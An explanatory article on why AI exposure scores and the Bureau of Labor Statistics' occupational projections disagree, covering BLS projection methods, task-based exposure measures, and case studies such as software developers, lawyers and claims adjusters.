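# Why AI exposure scores and official job projections disagree, and which to trust

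## What the two numbers measure

An occupational projection is an official estimate of how many jobs an occupation will have in about ten years if certain assumptions hold. An artificial intelligence (AI) exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, or how much of it people already use AI for. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency, makes the projections. Academics and AI companies produce most of the exposure scores, but since August 2026 BLS has published its own exposure categories alongside the projections.

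Occupations with similar AI exposure scores can have very different job projections. By one widely used score, large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative support. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calculated both figures in March 2026 from task ratings that other researchers had published in 2023. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), computer and mathematical employment grows by 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative support shrinks by 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs.

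BLS cites AI as a reason for both projections. It expects demand for AI systems to help raise computer employment, and automation tools that include AI to reduce the need for office staff.

### Occupations and tasks

An occupation is a category of jobs whose holders do similar work, such as web developer or dental hygienist. US agencies sort jobs into occupations using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a system of numerical codes last revised in 2018. The first two digits of a code give the major group, such as 15 for computer and mathematical occupations or 43 for office and administrative support. BLS publishes projections for 22 major groups and 831 detailed occupations. A group average can obscure large differences between occupations. For example, office and administrative support includes customer service representatives, whose numbers BLS expects to fall by 5%, and data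 entry keyers, for whom the trade publication TechInformed reports a projected fall of 26%.

Exposure scores start from tasks, the individual pieces of work that make up an occupation. The tasks usually come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, abilities and activities of each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which supplied the ratings behind the 94%, used a version of O\*NET with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Some of these tasks differ a lot even when O\*NET files them under the same broad activity. The execution of financial transactions, for example, includes a gambling cage worker (a casino cashier) cashing checks and processing credit card advances for patrons, and an online merchant e-mailing confirmation of a completed sale. The first task takes a person at a counter and the second takes only a computer,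 which is a reason to rate tasks and not just activities.

Researchers can compare the score and the projection for the same occupation using tables that match O\*NET's occupations to SOC codes. But the comparison assumes that an occupation is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues were unsure of this, and wrote that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of the work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

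### The projection: jobs in 2035, under assumptions

For each occupation, BLS estimates the number of jobs in a base year and projects the number ten years later. It publishes the change as a count and as a percentage. It gives no figures for the years in between, so an occupation that loses jobs until 2030 and then recovers could have the same published change as one that grows steadily.

BLS published its current projections on August 27, 2026. They show total employment rising 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, after growing 10.9% in the previous decade. BLS assumes that nearly everyone who wants work in 2035 will have it, which ties total employment to the size of the labor force, so the slowdown is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The news site Axios mentioned other reports that link slower job growth to a steep drop in immigration (*The top-growing jobs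 in the country*, 2026).

An occupation that grows by less than 3.5% gains jobs but loses some of its share of all employment. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations are an example, with projected growth of 1.5%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says that generative AI may limit demand for some of them. Only four of the 22 major groups in the BLS chart are projected to shrink: office and administrative support, farming, sales and production. Healthcare support grows fastest, at 13.3%. Projections for detailed occupations vary much more, from a 34% fall for word processors and typists to a 41% rise for nurse practitioners.

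The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls all of these projections, not forecasts. In its handbook of methods, it explains that a forecaster tries to predict actual outcomes, usually in the near term, while a projection shows where long-term trends lead if certain assumptions hold. BLS assumes that broad social trends continue, no major war or pandemic begins, current laws stay in force, the economy runs near full employment, and technology changes at about the same pace as in the past.

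The assumption about technology matters most for AI. BLS wrote in the notes to the release that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has historically. The assumption of full employment matters nearly as much, because it rules out mass unemployment before BLS projects any single occupation. If AI removed a million office jobs, the projected total would still have to be close to the size of the labor force, so other occupations would have to make up the difference.

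Still, BLS projections are closer to forecasts than the agency's wording suggests. The same handbook describes the projections as "likely outcomes" under the assumptions. BLS also checks old projections against what happened, which suggests that it expects them to come close.

### The exposure score: work that AI could do, or already does

An exposure score usually measures a share of an occupation's tasks or working time, on a scale from 0 to 1, though some publishers give only a rank. It describes AI as of a particular date and has no target year.

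Theoretical exposure is based on what people think AI can do. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task can meet this definition without the worker losing their job. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may keep the same job or take on twice as many clients.

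Observed exposure comes from records of what people use AI systems for, and it tends to be much lower than ratings of what is technically possible. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, counting automated use in full and use that assists a worker at half weight. The 2023 ratings treat authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions, the need for special software or the need for a human check can all limit uses that are technically possible.

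Anthropic describes the 94% from the opening comparison as an average of ratings in which a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and 0.5 if that would need extra software. An average of 94% would require chatbots alone to halve the time on at least 88% of the work, and the 90% for office occupations would require at least 80%. But the human raters in the 2023 study put only 3% of US workers in occupations where chatbots alone could do this for more than half of the tasks, and office and administrative support by itself has about 11% of US jobs. The two percentages are therefore probably closer to the study's upper bound, which counts both kinds of task in full. The label on Anthropic's chart, tasks that LLMs "could theoretically perform", is also stronger than what the raters judged, which was whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes.

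BLS built its own version out of five existing measures, three theoretical and two observed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, each of the 831 occupations falls into one of four classes: low, moderate, high or very high. Dental hygienists and firefighters are low, while web developers and personal financial advisors are very high. The classes are relative. If AI became twice as capable at every task tomorrow, the order of occupations could stay exactly as it is. (Readers who look for these categories now will find them under another name. The White House ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported, and BLS has begun to write "SI exposure".)

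Neither number includes an estimate of what AI will be able to do in 2035. The three theoretical measures that BLS used assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. The projections run to 2035 but assume that technology will keep changing at its historical pace.

Most people who make exposure scores do not offer them as forecasts of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues call exposure a proxy for potential economic impact. They do not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, or predict how soon employers will adopt it. BLS says its exposure categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, probabilities of adoption, or estimates of workers replaced. Anthropic's economists are a partial exception. They call observed exposure a measure of "displacement risk" and hope it will identify vulnerable jobs before the losses are visible. They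 do not forecast how many jobs will be lost, but they do treat higher exposure as a sign of higher risk.

### Why people read both as forecasts

People use these numbers to make decisions that depend on the future. BLS lists students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors among the users of its projections. State agencies use the national figures to make projections for their own areas, and policymakers draw on both when they decide which training programs to fund. A student choosing a four-year degree needs to know whether there will be jobs at the end of it. The closest answer available is a projection that assumes technology will change at its usual pace, and few students will keep that assumption in mind.

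BLS does little to discourage readers from treating its projections as measurements when it publishes figures as exact as a loss of 752,100 jobs. In a box in the release, the agency does warn that this precision doesn't reflect the uncertainty of long-range prediction, and it advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes. Its guidance on exposure is more awkward. The agency's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* repeats that an exposure category does not forecast growth or decline, then suggests that the category may help people make informed decisions about careers. It is hard to see how it could help unless it carried some information about future work, either the number of jobs or what they will involve.

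Bureau of Labor Statistics staff consult exposure estimates when they choose which occupations to research for the effects of AI, according to the agency's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. They then adjust a projection only where they find convincing evidence of a change. They therefore rely on a high score much less than a student does, treating it only as a reason to look more closely.

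In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) followed the 2023 ratings through later studies and found that policy analysts still relied on them, often without mentioning the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues had set out. Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, call the scores "signals, not forecasts". The ratings estimate whether a model of early 2023 could save time on a task, while policymakers want to know which workers need protection, and where.

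Headlines encourage readers to treat both numbers as measures of AI job destruction. Axios's *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) covered a measure that had so far produced only "limited evidence" of any effect on joblessness. In August, Axios set the new BLS projections against talk of an "AI job apocalypse", although BLS had not tested for one.

*Careers AI Will Reshape, Not Replace*, by the admissions consultancy College Transitions, combines the two numbers. It lists the 30 occupations with above-median exposure and the steepest projected declines, and describes them as careers where AI has already moved from reshaping the work to replacing it. But the declines are projections for a decade that has barely begun, and AI is not the only cause. For example, the list includes switchboard operators, whose decline BLS attributes to automated phone systems.

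### Three ways to disagree

An exposure score is a share of tasks and a job projection is a percentage change in jobs, so they can't contradict each other directly. They conflict only if we assume a link between them, usually that more exposure means less job growth. Under that assumption, they can disagree in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

Exposure scores and job projections can disagree. Computer and mathematical occupations are near the top for exposure, yet they are projected to grow about twice as fast as average. Either the projection is wrong or the rule that high exposure means weaker job growth is wrong. The rule may well be wrong here, since customers may buy more software when it gets cheaper. The rule can also hold for one occupation but not for another with similar exposure. BLS puts customer service representatives and web developers in its highest exposure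 class, yet it projects a 5% fall in employment for the representatives and growth of nearly 4% for the developers.

Across all occupations, exposure scores and projected growth can also be uncorrelated, so that knowing an occupation's score doesn't help to guess its projected growth. Anthropic found no correlation for the 2023 ratings and a slight negative one for its own observed measure. Both numbers can still help to predict employment, because they can reflect different causes. For example, an aging population drives much of the projected growth in healthcare, and no exposure score measures aging.

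The two numbers can also agree on the direction but differ on the size. Office and administrative support has high exposure and a projected decline, but 4.0% over ten years is a mild decline for work that is supposedly 90% exposed. Whether it is too mild depends on how many jobs disappear for each additional point of exposure. The score doesn't include that rate, so someone has to estimate it from what happened to exposed occupations in the past.

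## How the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in an occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with the population, then works through the whole economy to about 300 industries, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. Its handbook of methods lists six steps, which staff repeat until the results are consistent with one another. Exposure scores start with the tasks of a single occupation and leave out many factors that affect a projection, such as migration and consumer spending.

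### From population to jobs in each industry

BLS first projects the labor force. It starts with the Census Bureau's population projections, which rest on assumptions about births, deaths and migration. BLS leaves out active-duty troops and people in institutions, then estimates what share of each age, sex, race and ethnic group will have a job or be looking for one. To project this participation rate, staff extend its past trend in the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. This keeps the projected rate below 100%, which a straight line through the rate itself could eventually pass. For example, if a group's participation rose from 60% to 65% in one decade, an equal step in log odds would take it to 69.7% in the next. BLS then multiplies each group's rate by its population and adds the results to get the labor force.

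Staff then enter the labor force projection into a model of the US economy that BLS licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. They choose several other inputs themselves, including inflation, energy prices and the growth of labor productivity, which is output per hour of work. The model calculates gross domestic product (GDP) and its main components for an economy at full employment, when unemployment is at the rate that keeps inflation steady. The labor force is the main limit on growth in this model. Projected GDP would reflect a large increase in productivity from AI only if BLS entered faster productivity growth.

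The third step divides GDP into the products that final buyers purchase. Staff estimate consumer spending on each type of product from its past relationship with income, prices and buying habits. They also work out which industries receive the money. In the handbook's example, a sweater sells for $20, half of which is the shop's markup. BLS credits $10 to textiles and $10 to retail trade, because both industries need workers to supply the sweater.

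Industries also buy from each other. Someone who buys a car pays for the steel in it, but GDP doesn't count the carmaker's purchase of steel separately. BLS uses an input-output model to include these purchases. One table, B, gives the products that each industry uses per dollar of its output. Another, D, gives the share of each product that each industry makes. If e is the list of final purchases by product, the output of every industry, g, is:

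g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up the final products, the inputs to those products, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. If an economy had only one industry, and that industry used 40 cents of its own product to make each dollar of output, a dollar of final sales would require 1/(1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, of output.

In the fifth step, BLS converts output into jobs. For each industry, it estimates an equation that relates total hours of work to output, wages relative to the price of the output, and a trend that represents technological change. Another equation gives average weekly hours, which BLS uses to convert total hours into jobs. The industry figures must be consistent with total employment in the model of the whole economy. Staff also check whether the implied productivity growth fits the industry's history.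 If they expect technology to change the pattern, they can raise or lower the industry's employment.

### The National Employment Matrix

The last step uses the National Employment Matrix, a table of how many jobs each occupation has in each industry in the base year and ten years later. For the base year, BLS takes most of the staffing patterns (the share of an industry's jobs that each occupation holds) from a survey of employers. For the later year, its economists decide which shares will change. They mostly analyze self-employed workers by occupation alone, because survey counts of them are too small to study industry by industry.

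For everyone else, an occupation's projected employment is the sum of its jobs in each industry:

E = s₁N₁ + s₂N₂ + …

where N is the industry's projected employment and s is the occupation's projected share of it. Here is an invented example, with an occupation that exists in only two industries:

| | Jobs in the industry | Occupation's share | Occupation's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 1,000,000 → 1,100,000 | 5% → 4.5% | 50,000 → 49,500 |
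| Industry B | 500,000 → 480,000 | 2% → 2% | 10,000 → 9,600 |
| Both | 1,500,000 → 1,580,000 | | 60,000 → 59,100 |

The occupation loses 900 jobs, or 1.5%, even though the two industries together gain 80,000. To see why, suppose that the shares had stayed the same. Growth in Industry A would have added 5% of 100,000 jobs, or 5,000, and the decline of Industry B would have removed 2% of 20,000, or 400. The industry effect is therefore a gain of 4,600 jobs, or 7.7%. But the occupation's share of Industry A falls by half a percentage point, and half a percent of 1,100,000 is 5,500. This staffing effect more than cancels the gain. (It includes 500 jobs that come from applying the lower share to Industry A's growth. At the industry's original size, the cut would have cost only 5,000 jobs.)

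An exposure score might help predict the staffing effect, but it contains little information about the industry effect. For example, in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), BLS expected AI to moderate demand for medical records specialists by making medical coding more efficient. It still projected their employment to grow 7.1%, more than twice the average, because demand for healthcare was so strong.

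The shares within each industry must add up to 100%. When the occupation in the example falls to 4.5% of Industry A, other occupations must gain the other half point, or 5,500 jobs. If BLS spread these jobs in proportion to their shares, an occupation with 10% of the industry would gain about 580 jobs for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Staff review the rescaled shares to catch unintended changes like this. But cutting one occupation's share can't reduce the industry's total employment. If AI allows the whole industry to operate with fewer people, BLS has to include that in the previous step.

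BLS sorts the reasons for changing a share into five categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics list of factors behind the 2024–34 projections has examples of each:

| Type of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the industry produces | Logisticians gain share as e-commerce makes deliveries more complex |
| Sourcing | Who employs the workers | Human resources specialists gain share in consulting firms as other companies contract out this work |
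| Productivity | How the occupation does its work | Insurance underwriters lose share as automated systems process more applications |
| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does the task | Computer programmers lose share in computer systems design as other computer occupations do more programming |
| Capital/labor substitution | Whether a worker or a machine does the task | Compensation and benefits managers lose share as companies outsource their work or automate it with software |

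The list gives the direction of each change and a reason, but not the size. Economists estimate the effect of each trend and combine them into one change in the occupation's share, so it is hard to tell how much of a projected decline BLS attributes to AI. For example, TechInformed reported that BLS attributes the projected fall in data entry work between 2025 and 2035 to a mix of AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.

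### Where AI enters, and how fast

AI can raise or lower employment at several of these steps. In the 2025–35 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects data centers to increase demand for electricity, which helps employment in utilities grow by 9.8%. It also projects 120,400 more jobs, a rise of 25.1%, in the industry that includes data processing and web hosting. This industry growth can create jobs for electricians or accountants whose own work AI hardly changes. AI can also raise an occupation's staffing share. BLS expected training and development specialists to gain share between 2024 and 2034, partly because workers would need training to keep up with AI.

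The assumption that technology will change at its historical pace comes largely from the equations, which estimate each industry's technology trend from past data. That data already reflects earlier automation. If software has for twenty years been reducing the hours of work an industry needs, the projection will tend to continue that reduction before anyone considers a new AI product. BLS therefore assumes that AI and all other new technologies together will change employment about as quickly as technology has in the past.

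Employers can take years to reorganize work around a new tool, so rapid progress in AI models doesn't by itself show that this assumption is wrong. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen defend the assumption on these grounds. They write that technology has displaced workers in the past, but usually more slowly than technologists expected. They also mention smartphones, which have probably changed many workplaces but are unlikely to have cost many workers their jobs. In August 2026, the BLS acknowledged that recent developments in AI had raised the prospect of faster technological progress than in the past, but it kept the assumption.

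Analysts can depart from past trends for a particular occupation, but because they wait for convincing evidence, their projections can leave out serious risks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will cut employment in an occupation by 20%, and a 70% chance that it will have no effect. The average outcome is a 6% cut, but an analyst who waited for convincing evidence would probably project no cut. That is the most likely outcome, but a student choosing a career would also want to know about the 30% chance of a cut.

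The rule also excludes gains from AI that are too uncertain, so it doesn't always make projections too optimistic. It is practical, too, because BLS makes projections for more than 800 occupations, and if it adjusted them for every plausible claim about a new technology, many of the adjustments would be wrong.

### Film labs and self-driving trucks

Machovec and colleagues illustrate the rule with two older technologies. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were starting to replace film, and this threatened the jobs of photographic process workers, who develop and print photographs. Employment data did not yet show a decline, but digital cameras were already in use and improving quickly, and it was clear how businesses and consumers would adopt them. So BLS adjusted its models and projected that employment in the occupation would fall 23.6% between 2004 and 2014.

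Employment actually fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS analysts had convincing evidence that a decline was coming and correctly projected one before the data showed it, but they expected a loss of only about 20,400 jobs, and the real loss was 57,500. By 2023, just 9,200 jobs were left.

BLS decided not to adjust its projection for truck drivers. In the 2010s many people speculated that self-driving vehicles would replace them. BLS judged that regulation and public safety concerns would slow adoption, and that any effects were unlikely in the short to medium term. Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. When Machovec and colleagues published their article in February 2025, self-driving trucks had not yet had a meaningful effect on employment.

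These cases suggest that it helped to ask whether people were already adopting a technology, not just whether it might someday do the work. But BLS staff chose the two examples after they knew the results, so the examples are weak evidence that the rule works in general. We also can't tell from them how well it would work for a technology that spread through many occupations at once. Photographic processing is the closer comparison for work that customers can already get from an AI system, and BLS missed nearly two-thirds of the job losses there.

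### The AI case studies

Machovec and colleagues also explain how BLS treated AI in the 2023–33 projections, which it completed using information available in June 2024. They describe several occupations that AI might affect, whose projections differ widely. BLS projected that total employment would grow by 4.0% over the decade.

BLS projected that the number of software developers would rise by 17.9%, from about 1.69 million to 2.00 million. Its economists accepted that generative AI was well suited to writing, testing and documenting software. But they thought that higher productivity might make software cheaper and lead customers to buy more of it, and that companies would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They acknowledged that productivity gains could outweigh this extra demand, but found "no clear evidence" that this would happen. The evidence for the extra demand was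 also uncertain, but it was consistent with the occupation's past growth, so BLS did not need to depart from the trend.

In law, BLS expected AI to save time on document review and research. It projected growth of 5.2% for lawyers but only 1.2% for paralegals and legal assistants. Its economists argued that lawyers would still have to check AI output for errors and that clients would often prefer advice from a person. They also expected demand for legal services to stay strong, since firms that billed fewer hours could charge less. They expected AI to affect paralegals more than any other legal occupation.

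In the legal projections, AI affects both the industry's total employment and each occupation's share of it. BLS projected that employment in legal services would grow by only 1.6%, partly because it expected more firms to adopt AI tools. More than half of all lawyers work in this industry. If their share of its jobs had stayed the same, employment of lawyers elsewhere would have had to grow by about 9% for the whole occupation to reach its projected 5.2%. BLS more likely projected that lawyers would make up a larger share of the industry's jobs.

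BLS projected that employment of insurance claims adjusters, examiners and investigators would fall 4.4%, from 345,200 to 330,000. Insurers were already using drones to photograph damaged property. BLS expected AI to analyze the photographs and produce a first estimate of the payout, so that companies could handle claims with fewer staff. It projected a 9.2% decline for auto damage appraisers, a smaller occupation, because similar software could assess damage to vehicles. Insurers had already begun to automate the claims process, which made AI's effect easier to predict than it was for software jobs.

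BLS expected employment of personal financial advisors to grow by 17.1%, from 321,000 jobs to 375,900, despite competition from "robo-advisors", apps that give automated investment advice. Older people tend to have more savings and more complicated finances, and their share of the population is rising. In a 2023 survey that the economists cite, only 5.9% of robo-advisor users were in their sixties or older. But this is weak evidence about who will use the apps in 2033, because many users were in their forties in 2023 and may keep using them as they get older. The argument would be stronger if people switched to human advisors when their finances became complicated, though the survey doesn't show that they do.

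Even where BLS was most confident that AI would reduce demand, it projected fairly small losses. Machovec and colleagues expect AI to mainly affect occupations whose core tasks existing generative AI could most easily reproduce, such as medical transcriptionists, with a projected decline of 4.7%, and customer service representatives, with 5.0%. BLS projected a much larger decline, 23.6%, for photographic process workers, and the actual decline was far larger than that.

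### How the projections have changed

BLS makes new projections every year, so it can respond to evidence that an earlier round left out. Software developers have had the largest revisions among the five main case studies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022–32 came before the round that Machovec and colleagues describe. For 2024–34, the numbers are in O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and those for 2025–35 are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*:

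| Projection round | Developers at the start | Projected at the end | Growth | Growth in all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 1,594,500 | 2,004,900 | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

BLS now expects fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected for 2032. Projected growth is still about three times the average, but the number of jobs BLS expects the occupation to add has fallen from 410,400 to 174,700.

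In explaining the latest figure, BLS mentions AI only as a source of demand, saying that companies will need developers for AI, robotics, internet-connected devices and computer security. It does not explain why growth should be slower than in the previous round. One possible reason is that the number of developers rose by only 1.5% between the 2023 and 2025 base years, well below the pace of the earlier projections. AI may have contributed to that slowdown, but the totals alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

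Projections for the other occupations changed little relative to total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* gives projected growth of 4.2% for 2024–34, down from 5.2% in the previous round. Projected growth for paralegals fell from 1.2% to 0.2%, and the projected decline for claims adjusters grew from 4.4% to 5.1%. But projected growth in total employment also fell, by 0.9 percentage points. Compared with that total, lawyers went from 1.2 points above to 1.1 above, paralegals from 2.8 below to 2.9 below, and claims adjusters from 8.4 below to 8.2 below. The lower figures therefore probably reflect slower growth in the whole economy more than a new view of AI.

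For claims adjusters, the larger change came a year earlier. BLS had projected a 3.1% decline for 2022–32, while it expected total employment to grow by 2.8%. The gap was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.4 in the round that Machovec and colleagues describe. Between the same two rounds, projected growth for personal financial advisors rose from 12.8% to 17.1%. In the 2024–34 round, BLS still expected advisors to gain share in banking and securities because of the aging population, but it expected robo-advisors to offset part of the gain.

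BLS sometimes changes its reasoning about an occupation from one year to the next. In the 2023–33 round, it projected 8.2% growth for database administrators and argued that demand for data systems would outweigh AI's effect on productivity. But in its list of factors for 2024–34, BLS expects them to make up a smaller share of jobs in their industries as companies automate their tasks or give those tasks to other workers. The number of database administrators may not fall, since the industries that employ them may grow. Still, the change shows how quickly a judgment can go out of date when BLS has little historical evidence for it.

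In the 2025–35 round, projected growth in legal occupations rose from 2.7% to 2.9%, and in business and financial occupations from 5.2% to 5.5%. Projected growth in total employment rose more, from 3.1% to 3.5%. These are averages for whole groups, so they can't show whether BLS changed its outlook for lawyers, paralegals, claims adjusters or financial advisors.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually explains a new round of projections in its journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*. BLS's *Projections Overviews*, last updated on August 27, 2026, lists an article on the 2025–35 projections by Machovec and Rieley as forthcoming in fall 2026.

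## Scores of what AI could do in an occupation

Researchers have built theoretical exposure scores in three main ways. The best-known early score, from 2013, was based on judgments about whole occupations. Later scores were based on the abilities a job requires, and most recent ones are based on its tasks.

### Judging whole occupations

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked which occupations computers could take over. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, had recently made progress on work such as driving that many people had thought too hard to automate. Frey and Osborne took job counts from a BLS projections file but ignored its projections because, they wrote, BLS assumed "normal technological progress" and they wanted to allow for breakthroughs.

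Handel's *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* describes Frey and Osborne's method. Machine learning researchers at a seminar labeled 70 occupations, 1 if existing technology could automate them and 0 if it could not. They labeled only the occupations they felt surest about. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings of things that machines still did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model to predict the labels from these ratings. They then used the model to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data was automatable.

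Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations had 47% of US jobs in 2010, and Frey and Osborne thought the jobs might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". The 47% became famous as a forecast of job losses, but the score doesn't measure how many jobs will be lost. If an occupation with 100,000 workers has a probability of 0.7, that means there is a 70% chance that technology could do the job, not that 70,000 jobs will be lost.

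Handel cites one critic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained that the study implied a fall from 1 million US grounds maintenance workers to 50,000. Brooks seems to have made the same mistake, treating a 95% probability as a loss of 95% of the jobs. His stronger objection was that in 2017 no robots were doing this work, and nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could.

Handel, who worked at BLS, also notes that Frey and Osborne never tested the score against outside data. Their model predicted the experts' labels accurately, but the labels were opinions, so that accuracy shows only that the nine ratings reflect what the experts thought. The model also rated roofers, personal care aides and animal breeders as highly automatable, which Handel finds implausible. Three later studies that changed the assumptions estimated that only about 10% of jobs were at high risk.

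### Judging abilities

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and playing strategy games. They asked survey respondents whether each application was related to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as understanding speech or lifting heavy objects, but did not ask them whether AI could do a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the respondents were people on Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, and the data describes AI as of 2020.

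The share of respondents who see a connection gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. Adding up the ten numbers for an ability gives its exposure, A. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over abilities:

score = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where w is larger for abilities that matter more in the occupation. Suppose that a job needs only two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2, and that the first matters three times as much. Its score is (3 × 6 + 2) ÷ 4, or 5.

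A high score means that a job relies on abilities that people associate with AI. It doesn't show whether AI would use those abilities in the worker's place or help the worker use them. It also doesn't reflect what the abilities are for. A receptionist and a judge both need to understand speech, but for very different purposes. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a report from the US think tank EIG, explains exposure as the number of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform, but ranks occupations by the Felten score, which doesn't count tasks.

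### Judging tasks

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly, using the test of whether an LLM could cut the time by at least half with no loss of quality. They considered quality unchanged if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task got one of these labels:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM would not halve the time, or the work would get worse.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM could halve the time on its own, through a chatbot.
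- E2, exposure with extra software: an LLM could not do it alone, but someone could build software on top of one that would.

Raters marked tasks that depended on images separately, as E3, but the study counts these as E2. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, its three scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Take an invented occupation with five equally weighted tasks, two of them directly exposed, two exposed only with extra software and one unexposed:

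| Label | Tasks | Counted in α (strict) | Counted in β (middle) | Counted in ζ (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Eloundou and colleagues mostly report beta, and so do many later studies. Tasks that need extra software get half weight because the software takes investment, but nobody measured what the weight should be. With this weighting, very different jobs can have the same beta. An occupation scores 0.5 if a chatbot can speed up half of its tasks and even extra software can't speed up the rest. It also scores 0.5 if a chatbot alone can't speed up any of its tasks but extra software could speed up all of them.

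O\*NET marks some tasks as core to the occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight. If the unexposed task in the example were core and the other four supplemental, beta would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each applied the labels. The human raters were the researchers and people who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated 2,087 broad work activities, often without knowing which occupations the activities belonged to, while GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation.

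The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time needed. Each set of raters put only about one task in seven in this class, and two raters who each picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The correlation was only 0.22. The ratings were closer on beta, with a correlation of 0.59, and closer still after averaging over whole occupations, because mistakes about single tasks partly cancel out. So beta is more trustworthy for an occupation than for any one of its tasks.

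### What the scores leave out

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI would save 60% of a worker's time. If the five tasks in the example take equally long and AI halves the time spent on the two directly exposed ones, the worker saves 20%. With the extra software, the worker saves 40%. The savings could be larger, because a task gets the same label whether AI saves half the time or all of it.

Whether a company uses AI for a task also depends on cost. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a survey of research, describes an economic model in which a company gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a task takes $20 of a worker's time and AI could halve that, saving $10. If the software and the extra checking cost $12 each time, the company loses $2 by using AI, yet the task still counts as fully exposed.

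Frey and Osborne counted only full automation, so their score misses programs that help workers without replacing them. Eloundou and colleagues included these programs but didn't separate them from automation. None of the three scores accounts for demand.

The scores also don't measure adoption. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as negotiations, and tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgment, such as counseling. They also disagreed about tasks that older technology could already automate, such as making reservations. An LLM might halve the time a person takes to book a table, but a booking website may have replaced that person years ago.

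Handel explains that BLS separates three stages: a technology becomes technically feasible, companies introduce it, and it spreads. A theoretical score measures only feasibility, which is not enough for BLS to change a projection. Handel considers this a likely source of the difference between BLS and Frey and Osborne, and it may be a large part of why scores and projections disagree in general.

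Finally, the scores treat tasks as independent of one another. Two jobs get the same score if AI could do half of the tasks in each, even if those tasks are arranged differently. In one job, the exposed tasks might follow each other, so a worker can hand the whole sequence to AI and check the result once. In the other, they might alternate with tasks that only a person can do, so the worker has to explain, wait and check each time. Cohere (2026), summarizing research, reports that the order of exposed tasks matters as much as their number and changes which occupations look most at risk.

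### AI as it stood in 2023

Eloundou and colleagues collected their ratings before GPT-4 was available through ChatGPT. Felten's data is three years older. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that researchers still used the 2023 ratings in studies of employment in 2026, partly because the rating exercise was not designed to be repeated.

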